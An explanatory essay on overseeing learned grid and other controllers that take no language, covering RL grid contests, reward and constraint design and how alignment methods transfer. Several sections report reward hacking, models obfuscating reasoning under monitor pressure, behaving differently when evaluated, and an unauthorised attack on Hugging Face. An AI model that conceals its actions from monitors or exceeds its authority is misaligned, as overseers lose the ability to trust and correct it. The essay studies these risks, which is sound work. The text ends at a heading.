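# Overseeing learned controllers that cannot be instructed or questioned in language

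## What are learned controllers, and why can their operators not talk to them?

A learned controller is a computer program that repeatedly reads measurements and responds to each reading with an action, in a way it has learned from data or simulation. Such programs can switch power lines, set the rate at which a computer sends data, order stock for a warehouse or rank the videos on a phone screen. In an older automatic control such as a thermostat, an engineer writes the rule that links measurement to action. A learned controller gets its rule from training, often as millions of adjustable numbers in a neural network, and nobody can read that rule like a rulebook. The controller works only with numbers, so its operator, the person or team responsible for the equipment or service it acts on, cannot give it an order in a sentence or ask it for a reason.

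Electricity transmission is a convenient place to see how such a program works, because researchers there share a public simulator and a well-documented task.

### A grid agent, step by step

High-voltage lines join substations, and power spreads over all the available lines according to physical law, so nobody can send it from one particular generator to one particular town. If a line drops out, its load moves to the remaining lines and may overload them. Operators can relieve a crowded line by paying power stations to produce more or less (redispatch) or by changing which lines connect to which. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, stress that switching is cheap because it uses remote-controlled breakers already in the grid. Choosing an arrangement is hard because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the grid.

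RTE, the French transmission operator, built Grid2Op, an open-source simulator of this problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") improves by trial and error, guided by a score. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) models the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential decisions.

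Every five minutes of simulated time, the agent receives an *observation*: the loading of each line, the connections inside each substation, the output of each generator and the demand at each point. The loading of a line, written $\rho$, is the flow through it divided by the most it can carry without overheating, so $\rho = 1.07$ means the flow is 7 per cent over the limit. The agent then returns an *action*. It can disconnect or reconnect a line, change generation and, on some grids, charge or discharge batteries. It can also split a substation. Each substation has two busbars, the metal bars to which lines, generators and customers attach. Moving some of these attachments to the other bar turns one junction into two and sends power by different routes.

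The simulator calculates the new flows and applies the next demand, weather and faults. A transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the grid. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Under the default settings in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line trips after two steps above its limit, or at once if the overload is large enough, and stays out for ten steps (fifty minutes). The agent may alter only one substation and one line per step, so it cannot undo a bad position all at once. The run fails as soon as any customer or generator loses its connection.

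What the agent learns is a *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. A recorded sequence of observations and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, is a *trajectory*. A *reward function* $r$ scores every step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

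Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy $\pi$ produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away (a little over eight hours on this grid) counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. The formula represents what people want only through $r$, and designers choose $r$ differently even for nearly the same job. One successful agent earned reward by keeping the grid running for longer, while another lost reward in proportion to the total overload on its lines.

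The overload-based agent comes from *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) and combines a learned switching policy with a conventional redispatch program. The paper shows it operating a grid of 118 substations and 186 lines on a simulated summer day. At eight in the morning the forecast put the busiest line above its limit, and the system made a switching move. Around half past nine, when the line loading on an untouched grid would have been approaching 120 per cent, it added a moderate redispatch. Over the day it needed about 60 per cent less redispatch than a version that could only redispatch, and about 80 per cent fewer switching operations than a version that could only switch. The record of that morning consists of loadings, switch positions and megawatts, with no reason for choosing that switching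 move over the thousands of others.

### The L2RPN competitions

In 2019, RTE launched a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN. The first used a toy grid with 14 nodes and allowed only switching. By the spring of 2020, the grid had 36 substations and about 65,000 possible switching actions. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the next contest, held later in 2020, which drew more than 300 participants. The contest had a robustness track, where a scripted opponent cut heavily loaded lines at random times, and an adaptability track, where agents faced mixes of wind, solar and conventional power that they had not seen in training.

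Each agent was tested on 24 hidden weeks, with 2,016 decisions per week. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0, and keeping supply up for the whole week scored 80. Running the grid more cheaply as well earned up to 20 more points. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. A rule-based program from the organisers scored about 25 on the robustness track. In nine of that track's 24 weeks, nearly all of them in winter, no agent kept supply up to the end. No agent on either track earned the points for lower cost.

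These results are weaker evidence for pure learning than the rankings suggest. Every learning agent in the top ten tested its candidate actions in the simulator before choosing one; the organisers wrote that the teams "did not totally trust RL only decisions". A simple program with no learning, which simulated a fixed list of 200 switching actions, came second on the adaptability track, less than two points behind the winner. Van der Sar and colleagues report that Fuxjäger's team won the 2022 contest with a learned agent, but second and third place again went to entries without one. So a "learned controller" for a grid is often a learned stage that narrows the options, combined with ordinary code that checks them and rules for when to do nothing.

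The contest grid is also easier to run than a real one. The simulator controls voltage and balances supply and demand automatically. Real operators must keep the grid secure against the loss of any single component, a standard known as N-1, whereas the basic L2RPN rules require only that the grid survive its present condition. The 2021 round made the task more like control-room work by adding an alarm that an agent could raise for a human.

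### The same loop in other settings

Observation, action and reward also describe many other jobs, and the table compares three of them with the grid. In congestion control, a program decides how fast a computer may send data over a shared network. In logistics, it decides how much stock to order or which vehicle takes which job. In a recommender system, it decides the order in which a person sees posts, films or products.

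| | Power grid | Network congestion control | Stock ordering and dispatch | Recommender ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Line loadings, connections, generation, demand | Delays, lost packets, delivery rate | Stock levels, expected demand, delivery times, vehicle positions | A user's past behaviour, the available items, time and device |
| Outputs | Reconnect a line, split a substation, change generation | A sending rate, or a cap on data in transit | Order quantities, vehicle assignments | An ordered list |
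| Time per decision | Five minutes in Grid2Op | Milliseconds to a fraction of a second | Seconds for vehicles, a day or a week for orders | A fraction of a second |
| Who operates it | Control-room engineers | Network or service engineers | Planners and dispatchers | The platform's engineers and product managers |
| Who is affected | Everyone connected to the grid, and power producers | Users of the connection, and others on the same link | Customers, suppliers, drivers | Users, people whose work is ranked, the wider public |
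| How an error shows | A line trips, perhaps a blackout, within minutes | Slow or stalled traffic; unfairness to other users can pass unnoticed | Empty shelves or surplus stock, days or weeks later | Often no visible fault; what people see shifts over months |

The bottom row matters most for oversight. A grid operator learns quickly and clearly that something has gone wrong, though the damage may already be done. A recommender, however, can serve its users badly for a year while every chart its operator sees is rising. Time per decision also matters, because an engineer can read and reject a proposal in five minutes but not in a few milliseconds. Learned controllers also work in data-centre cooling, which is near the grid end of the table.

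### Instructions in, explanations out

People who work together on critical equipment spend much of their time talking. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), writing from inside RTE, argue against a fully autonomous grid. They say the grid cannot do without coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability, and that only humans can reasonably provide these today. Several operators act on the same network at once, and each must answer for their own actions. A learned controller takes no part in their conversations because it lacks a conversational channel. The term covers two separate things, and a system could have either without the other: a way to give it instructions in words, and a way to get answers or explanations back in words.

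Operators cannot instruct a Grid2Op agent in language, because its input is a fixed list of measurements and its training never linked any action to any word. If a repair crew will spend the afternoon near a certain line, for example, the shift leader may want that line lightly loaded until the crew has left. The shift leader could tell a human colleague this in one sentence, but somebody must turn the request into a number or a piece of code before the agent can use it.

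Designers can provide a few such numbers in advance. Fuxjäger and colleagues gave their system a dial, $\alpha$, running from 0 (only redispatch) to 1 (only switching), so that an operator could set a preference between the two remedies. The dial worked, but its effect was uneven. Turning it from 0.25 to 0.5 cut redispatch from 96 to 20 per cent of the redispatch-only level, and raised switching from 3 to 57 per cent of the switching-only level. An operator would have to run the system to find out what a setting of 0.4 does. The dial also expresses only that one preference, so it doesn't help with the repair crew.

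Explanations are missing for a different reason. The policy outputs only an action, such as a new arrangement at substation 16, a hub that all three leading agents in the 2020 contest used often. An operator can simulate the action to confirm that the overload disappears, but the simulation doesn't show why the policy chose it. The policy may have responded to the overloaded line, or to some other pattern that happened to accompany overloads in the training data. This is a practical worry because Baidu's winning agent, unlike nearly all its rivals, took calendar variables such as the month or the hour among its inputs. If a policy relies on these variables, its actions can look sensible until demand stops following the season.

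None of this applies in the same way to a language-model agent, a system built on the kind of model behind chatbots, which reads text and issues commands to software. Such an agent could operate the same breakers, but it would also accept the sentence about the repair crew and give reasons when asked, though those reasons might not be accurate. So far, language models have been used on the grid more for desk work than for switching. *Power system operational reliability evaluation with retrieval-augmented generation enhanced large language model*, by Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, for instance, uses a language model that looks up documents to evaluate the reliability of dispatch, which includes checking decisions against operating regulations. A language model has an obvious advantage in that work because it involves text, but using a few thousand measurements to choose among 65,000 switching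 actions is a different kind of problem.

### How far such controllers are in use

Whether a person can approve a learned program's actions depends partly on how fast it must act. Nobody can approve each ranked list before a user sees it, or each change in how fast a computer sends data, so a learned program can do these jobs only if it acts unattended. Inventory orders leave time for a planner to review them. On power grids, people still decide how much control to hand over, and most of what the industry calls AI there gives advice.

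GridOptions, used by the Dutch operator TenneT, is one of the first such tools in a control room. It offers staff several plans for relieving congestion and, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), leaves them in full control. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that it covers eight substations and plans only for the following day, because the calculations take too long for anything sooner. GridOptions screens arrangements by computing the power flows for each, so it is not a learned controller. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, May 2026) presents an optimiser that is not a learned controller either, which planners at two European operators were evaluating at the time. It randomly changes candidate arrangements, keeps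 the good ones, and starts afresh for each situation. It has to finish within 15 minutes because German planners have about 45 minutes for this step, Belgian planners have under 30, and both need the remaining time to review the proposals.

NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed tools of this type, but found only a handful in the early stages of using machine learning for them. Local distribution grids also use advisory tools. China Daily (2025) reported that a dispatcher in Jiaxing, in eastern China, used a decision-support system called Qihang to help deal with a tripped line hours after a typhoon in July 2025.

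Reinforcement learning for switching is mostly still at the demonstration stage. Jendrian (2026), of the Technical University of Munich, announced a live demonstration for a conference in Berlin in September 2026. It would show agents that propose switching actions after a fault. The agents had learned on a standard test network, and Jendrian described them as decision support.

Autonomous operation exists in narrower jobs. Between January and May 2025, the Swiss transmission operator put into service a program that decides how much balancing energy the country needs and activates it without human approval. It does not switch lines. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the difficult decision is which of two reserves to call on, one for ordinary imbalances and one the company prefers to save for critical moments. Operators keep an overview and check the results regularly. According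 to Swissgrid (2026), the program began as an adviser, but control-room staff hardly used it, partly because it took up so much of their time; the company brought in interns to raise the usage rate before it automated the whole step. Swissgrid calls the program artificial intelligence without describing its training, and it may well be a forecast joined to a cost calculation rather than a learned policy.

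A clearer case of reinforcement learning on live equipment comes from Xinchang County in eastern China. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local grid. A reinforcement-learning agent ended the reverse flow by issuing commands to halt hydropower units and changing the operation of five lines. This is a single report from a state news agency about a pilot, and it does not state whether a dispatcher confirmed the commands. The lines ran at 10 and 35 kilovolts, well below transmission voltage, so a mistake would have affected a district rather than a region.

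PJM coordinates the transmission grid across much of the eastern United States. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), foresees uses for AI such as outage planning, forecasting and operator training, but says, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

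## Which alignment methods depend on language, and what can replace them?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Many of its best-known methods are now used on chat models, where the work and the supervision both consist of text. Some of these methods would suit any system that acts and receives a score, though they are usually applied to text. Others need one party that can write and another that can read. The table covers seven of these methods.

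| Method | Use with a chat model | Part that needs language | Counterpart for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions and principles | Developers and users state what they want, and training rewards answers that fit | The statement, and the model's grasp of what it implies | A reward function, numerical limits, a few adjustable settings |
| Learning from human preferences | People pick the better of two answers | Only the items they compare | People pick the better of two recorded clips of behaviour |
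| Reading written reasoning | A person or program reads the model's working notes | All of it | No direct one; simulated forecasts of what an action will do |
| Questioning and debate | People ask the model about its conduct, or two models argue before a judge | All of it | Changing an input and rerunning the policy; simulating rival proposals |
| Test prompts | Testers write requests meant to provoke bad behaviour | The form of the test, and often the marking | Scenarios with faults, unusual weather or odd demand |
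| Inspection of internals | Researchers look for patterns in the network that track a concept | Naming what they find | The same search, matched against physical measurements |
| Limits on actions | Software blocks certain commands, files or websites | Judging whether a text or command is harmful | A shield: a program that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones |

### Instructions, tests, inspection and limits

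A chat model can follow a short written principle, such as "Never risk a hospital's supply to save money", because it has already absorbed enough text to connect the words with hospitals, risk and money. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) notes that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, which suggests that it had learned something general about obeying. For a grid controller without this background, designers must mark which demand point is the hospital, decide how much reward the controller loses if the hospital loses power, and make sure that the training scenarios include situations where that could happen.

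Testing with hostile prompts is much easier to adapt to controllers that don't use language. The scripted opponent in the L2RPN contest played roughly the same role as a tester who writes such prompts. Scoring is easier for a grid controller than for a chat model, because the simulator reports whether the power supply was maintained, while a person has to read the chat model's reply and decide whether it was harmful. However, a scenario can test only what the simulator can represent.

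Limits on actions may work better for agents that don't use language. An agent that writes its own commands can produce one that nobody foresaw, so the software that restricts it has to work out what the command would do. A switching agent chooses from a fixed list, and a shield can simulate each choice before it reaches a breaker. But the shield catches only harm that appears within the period it simulates. A recommender that slowly narrows what a person sees would pass if each ranked list were checked separately.

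Researchers can inspect a controller's network much as they inspect a chat model's, since both consist of numbers. Ngo and colleagues cite findings from systems without language. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had learned concepts that human chess players use, such as king safety, and a car-racing policy trained only on reward had learned to predict the results of its actions. Language mostly helps researchers name such patterns. It can also mislead them, because programs that translate a network's internal numbers into sentences sometimes produce claims that the numbers don't support.

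### Preference learning began with movement

Preference learning is familiar from chatbots, but its best-known early demonstration involved simulated robots and old video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write a formula for, such as a simulated robot's backflip.

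Their method has three parts that run at the same time. A policy acts in the simulator. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second neural network, the reward predictor $\hat r$, adjusts itself to agree with the choices so far, and the policy trains on the rewards it predicts. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

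$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of a clip. If the two clips have equal total reward, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to about 73 per cent and a lead of 3 to about 95. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Since people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, the researchers also assumed that one choice in ten was random. They trained several reward predictors and showed people the pairs on which these disagreed most, although on some tasks this way of choosing pairs made the results worse.

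People judged less than 1 per cent of what the policy did. For the simulated robots, the team used 700 human comparisons per task, each typically taking three to five seconds. Across all the experiments with real people, a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The backflip took about an hour of feedback.

Christiano and colleagues credit work from 2012 that had already used comparisons of trajectories to learn on much simpler problems, and describe their own contribution as scaling it up. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) then combined such comparisons with recordings of people playing. By the time Ngo and colleagues wrote, preference learning had become central to aligning leading language models.

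Language had only a small role in the 2017 experiments. The people who judged the clips read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and the policy received no words. The method therefore suits learned controllers in principle, and people can use it to repair a faulty reward function as well as to build one. Inexpensive judges are harder to find for some controllers, however. Almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one in a few seconds, but two half-hour recordings of 186 line loadings mean little to anyone except a grid engineer, who may also need a good display to interpret them.

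### Questioning a policy by changing its inputs

Asking a chat model why it did something takes almost no effort, but the answers are not very reliable. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares ways of detecting misconduct by the open model Qwen3.6-27B, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Asking the model follow-up questions scored 0.776, while giving the transcript to a different, stronger model scored 0.828. In one example, the model falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked.

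The best result, 0.907, came from training the same network to answer questions about itself in a separate role, with rewards for answers that matched its actual behaviour. Some training questions were about how the model would respond to a specific edit to its input.

An engineer can test what a controller relies on by editing its input and running the policy again. To find out whether Baidu's winning grid agent relied on its calendar inputs, an engineer could replace January with July, keep every line loading the same, and see whether the chosen action changed. This would measure the policy's behavior directly instead of relying on its account of itself. However, a changed action would show that the month matters but not why, and the engineer has to think of testing the month. Some edits also create conditions that could never occur on a real grid, where the policy's response may mean nothing.

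Debate has a weaker counterpart for controllers that don't use language. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge may learn of a consideration nobody had thought of. With controllers, operators can simulate two proposed actions from the same starting point and see which leaves the power lines less loaded. This shows which action scored better, but neither controller can point out what the score omits.

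### What operators lose and gain

Without language, operators lose the model's ability to refuse, as well as an easy way to question it. Developers can train a chat model to decline harmful requests, including in situations they never listed. A controller returns an action at every step. "Do nothing" may be one of its options, but the policy will choose it only where training rewarded it, and on an overloaded grid doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice.

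They also lose the knowledge of human norms that comes with text. A chat model was trained on many accounts of blackouts, complaints and court cases, and it can infer that people would object to cutting off the same village every evening even if no rule forbids it. A controller that minimises total overload has no information about fairness between villages unless its designers quantify it. This may be the most serious loss, because knowledge of norms can cover wishes that designers forgot to state.

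But these controllers are far easier to test. Their actions form a known set, and the outcomes are often physical quantities that a meter can record independently of the controller. Simulators are fast, so engineers can replay any decision from a test with one action changed. These advantages are greatest on the grid and in data-centre cooling, and smaller for recommenders, where a simulator would have to imitate people and the outcome that matters may be whether a user is glad, a year later, to have spent the time.

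### Is the loss of explanations fatal?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use programs to check this reasoning for signs of trouble. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with coding agents in which monitors caught more reward hacking (earning a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted) when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs. The operator of a learned controller sees only actions and outputs. Written reasoning can also help investigators after an incident. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Wildeford said that reading the models' reasoning was one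 of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

But written reasoning can also mislead. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very probably caused the decline.

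OpenAI researchers had seen the same pattern in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a little training against a monitor of the reasoning improved behaviour, but too much produced models that hid their intent and kept cheating. Models may learn to hide their intent even when developers penalise only the final output. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning. Some of the reasoning may also stop being text. Kahn reports that OpenAI's Astra model does part of its reasoning without words, although the company's chief scientist and other researchers there replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

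Defenders of monitoring can accept all of this because, as Fu and colleagues point out, a trace may be useful evidence even if it is not a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Google's own figures support this point, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end of that run. Fu and colleagues also trained models to describe more openly what had influenced them, and monitors generally did better as a result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several rival laboratories, calls the method a "new and fragile opportunity", which seems fair.

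The operator of a learned controller loses something valuable by not being able to ask for its reasons, even though chat models sometimes leave things out when they give theirs. How much this matters depends on what else the operator can check. If a switching action overloads a line, a simulation will show the overload whatever the reason for the action. Reasons are most useful for cases that nobody has simulated, because they can reveal that a policy behaved well on the tests for a bad reason. Without them, engineers have to find such cases by searching, which takes more work and can miss some. This is a serious loss, but I don't think it rules out effective oversight of a controller with a fixed list of actions and a good simulator. It comes closer to doing so for a recommender, which has neither a trustworthy simulator nor an agreed measure of success.

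Google's experience is also a warning about systems that write nothing. If engineers train a controller to avoid setting off an anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual behaviour, training will favour bad behaviour that the detector misses as much as good behaviour. The detector remains a more independent check if engineers keep it out of the reward function.

### Can a narrow controller deceive its operator?

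Much of the disagreement here comes from using "deception" to mean both misleading someone and intending to mislead them. Reward hacking can mislead people without any intent. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that researchers were training, through human feedback, to grasp a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the human judges rewarded it. The policy misled the judges, but it needed no concept of a judge or a false belief, because training strengthened whichever movements had earned reward.

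Strategic deception is a stronger notion, in which a system behaves well because it predicts what its overseers would do if it behaved badly. Ngo and colleagues connect this with *situational awareness*, which includes a system's knowledge that it is a machine-learning system in training and of how people will respond to its behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* treats this awareness and the ability to reason about and get around oversight as prerequisites for scheming, and argues that a model that fails tests of these abilities very likely cannot scheme successfully. The tests were built for language models and a switching agent could not take them, but the reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to such an agent, because its measurements of the grid contain no description of an engineer, a training process or a decision to switch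 it off.

There is contrary evidence from systems even simpler than a grid agent. Ngo and colleagues recount a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small computer programs that evolved by selection. The organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Selection had favoured a response to some feature of the test, which did not require the organisms to understand what a test was.

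A controller could acquire the same habit from any input that differs between testing and use. For instance, if engineers penalised risky switching only in scenarios with a scripted opponent, a policy might learn to be careful when lines are failing at random and careless otherwise. It would pass the robustness test and then take risks on an ordinary day. Richer inputs would bring it closer to modelling people. If a controller lost reward whenever an operator overrode it, and the night shift overrode it less often, training could push its more questionable moves into the night. An engineer who discovered this would probably call it concealment, although a correlation between the time of day and the penalty would explain it completely.

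Strategic deception is unlikely in today's narrow controllers, but behaviour that misleads an inspector in the same way is a real possibility. Inspectors can take similar precautions against both, using tests that the policy cannot distinguish from ordinary operation and some performance measurements that are not part of its reward. Recommenders are the most concerning case because their inputs consist largely of human reactions, so they may well learn detailed models of people, though of users rather than the engineers who oversee the system.

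## How can goals and limits be written without words, and how do they go wrong?

A control room might have a rule that any line over its limit must be back under it within 15 minutes. Engineers can give this rule to a learned controller as a penalty in the reward function, a limit on an expected cost, or a formula in temporal logic (a notation for statements about the order and timing of events). Each version means something slightly different, and each has loopholes that a person would not read into the rule.

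On a grid that moves in five-minute steps, 15 minutes is three steps. Let $\kappa_{\ell,t}$ be the number of consecutive steps, ending at step $t$, at which line $\ell$ has been above its limit. The count returns to zero when the loading $\rho_{\ell}$ falls to 1 or below. The controller breaks the rule when the count reaches 4, because the line is then still overloaded 15 minutes after the first reading above the limit. In the AI4RealNet benchmark, a 2026 contest from the L2RPN series, simulated protection equipment disconnects a line at the same count (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*).

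### A price in the reward

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, present a set of grid-control tasks that academics built with staff of French, British and German transmission operators. Its reward function is typical of the field:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The first term adds points for every step that the grid keeps running. The second adds up the spare capacity on all the lines, counting overloads as negative, and the third subtracts points for redispatch and lost energy. An engineer could add the 15-minute rule as a fourth term that subtracts $w$ points per step for every line whose count has passed 3.

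The weight $w$ is the amount subtracted from the total when an overload runs one step late. Suppose that it is 50 and that the redispatch needed to relieve the line in time would subtract 80. A policy that maximises the total will let the overload run one step late and lose the 50. The penalty can also rise with time. Krame Kadurha's team score possible actions with a formula that penalises the same overload twice as heavily at its third step as at its first. This favours earlier action, but a large enough saving elsewhere can still outweigh the penalty.

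Setting every penalty very high causes a different problem. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, warn that if rewards are mostly negative, an agent may learn to crash the grid early to stop the losses. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step and 500 points for a blackout. It would lose 2,016 points by running the grid for a week (2,016 steps), but only 500 by causing a blackout immediately. Their reward is therefore never negative in normal operation and has a fixed maximum per step.

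The weights also may not reflect anyone's judgement of what matters. For redispatch tasks, RL2Grid gives survival a sixth of the weight of cost. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, use a reward with the same three terms but give survival twice the weight of cost. The two teams may scale the terms differently, but both chose the weights by trying combinations and keeping those that trained best. RL2Grid's team chose its discount factor of 0.9 the same way. At that value, a reward one hour away counts 28 per cent as much as an immediate one, although the task lasts a month.

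### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and adds a separate cost with a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

For the 15-minute rule, $c_t$ is the number of lines whose count is above 3 at step $t$, and $d$ might be 0.1 late steps per week. The engineer now states the limit in its own units and leaves the price to the training algorithm, which usually works on the Lagrangian form of the problem:

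$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for one late step. The algorithm improves the policy using the current penalty, then raises $\lambda$ if the average cost is above the limit or lowers it towards zero if the cost is below, and repeats. In the earlier example, $\lambda$ would rise until it passed 80, and the policy would then choose the redispatch.

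The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many possible weeks, so it doesn't bound what happens in any one of them. For example, suppose two policies each run for 1,000 weeks. The first has one late step in each of 100 weeks and none in the rest. The second has 100 late steps in a single week, which could mean a large part of the grid tripping, and none in the other 999. Both average exactly 0.1 late steps per week, so both satisfy the constraint. By Markov's inequality, the limit guarantees only that the chance of a week with $k$ or more late steps is at most $d/k$, which is one in 1,000 for $k = 100$. This restricts how often a disaster of a given size can happen, but not how large a disaster can be.

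A limit of zero is the exception. Costs can't be negative, so if their average is exactly zero, bad weeks have zero probability. But training estimates the average from a finite number of simulated weeks, which may not include the dangerous one.

Grid operators nevertheless want a limit of zero for the worst failures. RL2Grid has two kinds of constraint, based on the main ways that real grids fail. One covers lost supply. At each step it adds one to a total if generation falls short of demand, and adds another if part of the grid has become an electrical island, cut off from the rest. A real grid must meet this constraint at every moment, but Marchesini and colleagues recast it as a limit of zero on the total over the run, because popular training methods handle totals more easily.

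The other constraint covers overloads:

$$C_{\text{TLO}}(t) = \sum_{\ell} \left(O_{\ell,t} + D_{\ell,t}\right)$$

Here $O_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if line $\ell$ is above its limit, and $D_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if the simulator has disconnected the line to protect it. Without $D$, an agent could end the penalty for an overload by letting the line trip. As defined, the formula still adds no penalty for a line that the agent itself opens.

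A constrained (Lagrangian) version of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed to control the smallest grid, which had 14 substations and 50 permitted actions. It still often broke its limits, and its overloads were worse than those of the unconstrained agents. Ordinary PPO kept the same grid running for 74 per cent of the month on average, and for 99 per cent when a fixed rule made it do nothing while every line was below 95 per cent of capacity. The paper's main text sets the limit for lost supply at zero but its appendix gives 50, so it is unclear how strict the limit was.

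The authors suspect that constraints made the task too hard to learn, and Marzari's team offer some support. They note that constraints discourage exploration, and they restarted part of the training from states where the agent had previously acted unsafely. On a toy grid with six substations, this gave Lagrangian methods a better balance of reward and cost. Better training may therefore fix some of the failures, but it would not change what a limit on an average means.

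### A formula about time

Temporal logic began in philosophy, and the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. A later version, signal temporal logic, handles measurements and clock times. In it, the 15-minute rule becomes:

$$\Box\left(\rho_\ell > 1 \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,\,15\text{ min}]}\; \rho_\ell \le 1\right)$$

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some moment within the stated interval". The formula therefore means that whenever line $\ell$ is above its limit, it must be at or below the limit at some moment in the next 15 minutes. Each trajectory either satisfies or breaks this rule, regardless of what happened in other weeks or how much money the delay saved.

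A program can check a recording against the formula and also calculate how close it came to failing. The margin for this rule is

$$m = \min_t \; \max_{0 \le k \le 3} \left(1 - \rho_{\ell,\,t+k}\right)$$

For each starting step, the calculation takes the lowest loading within the next 15 minutes, then reports the worst case over the whole recording. If a line has successive loadings of 0.97, 1.04, 1.06, 1.02, 0.98 and 0.95, the overload lasts three steps and the margin is 0.02, so the line passes narrowly. If the fifth reading were 1.01, the margin would be −0.01 and the trajectory would fail.

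Engineers can use the margin as a reward, but training then maximises its average, which doesn't guarantee that each trajectory satisfies the formula. The formula keeps its strict meaning when a program uses it to judge finished recordings or to block actions while the controller runs. It must also be paired with a reward, because it separates acceptable trajectories from unacceptable ones without ranking the acceptable ones.

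A precise formula can still be wrong. A line could satisfy the rule while overloaded for 45 minutes of every hour, if it repeatedly spent three steps above its limit and one just below. The controller could also open the line, which immediately cuts its loading to zero but shifts the power onto neighbouring lines. An engineer who noticed both gaps could require the line to be in service and to stay below its limit for the following hour. But the new rule would forbid opening the line even when that is the right remedy, and would count a second, unrelated fault within the hour as the controller's failure. A human operator would resolve these cases by asking a question or two.

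### More capable agents, worse results

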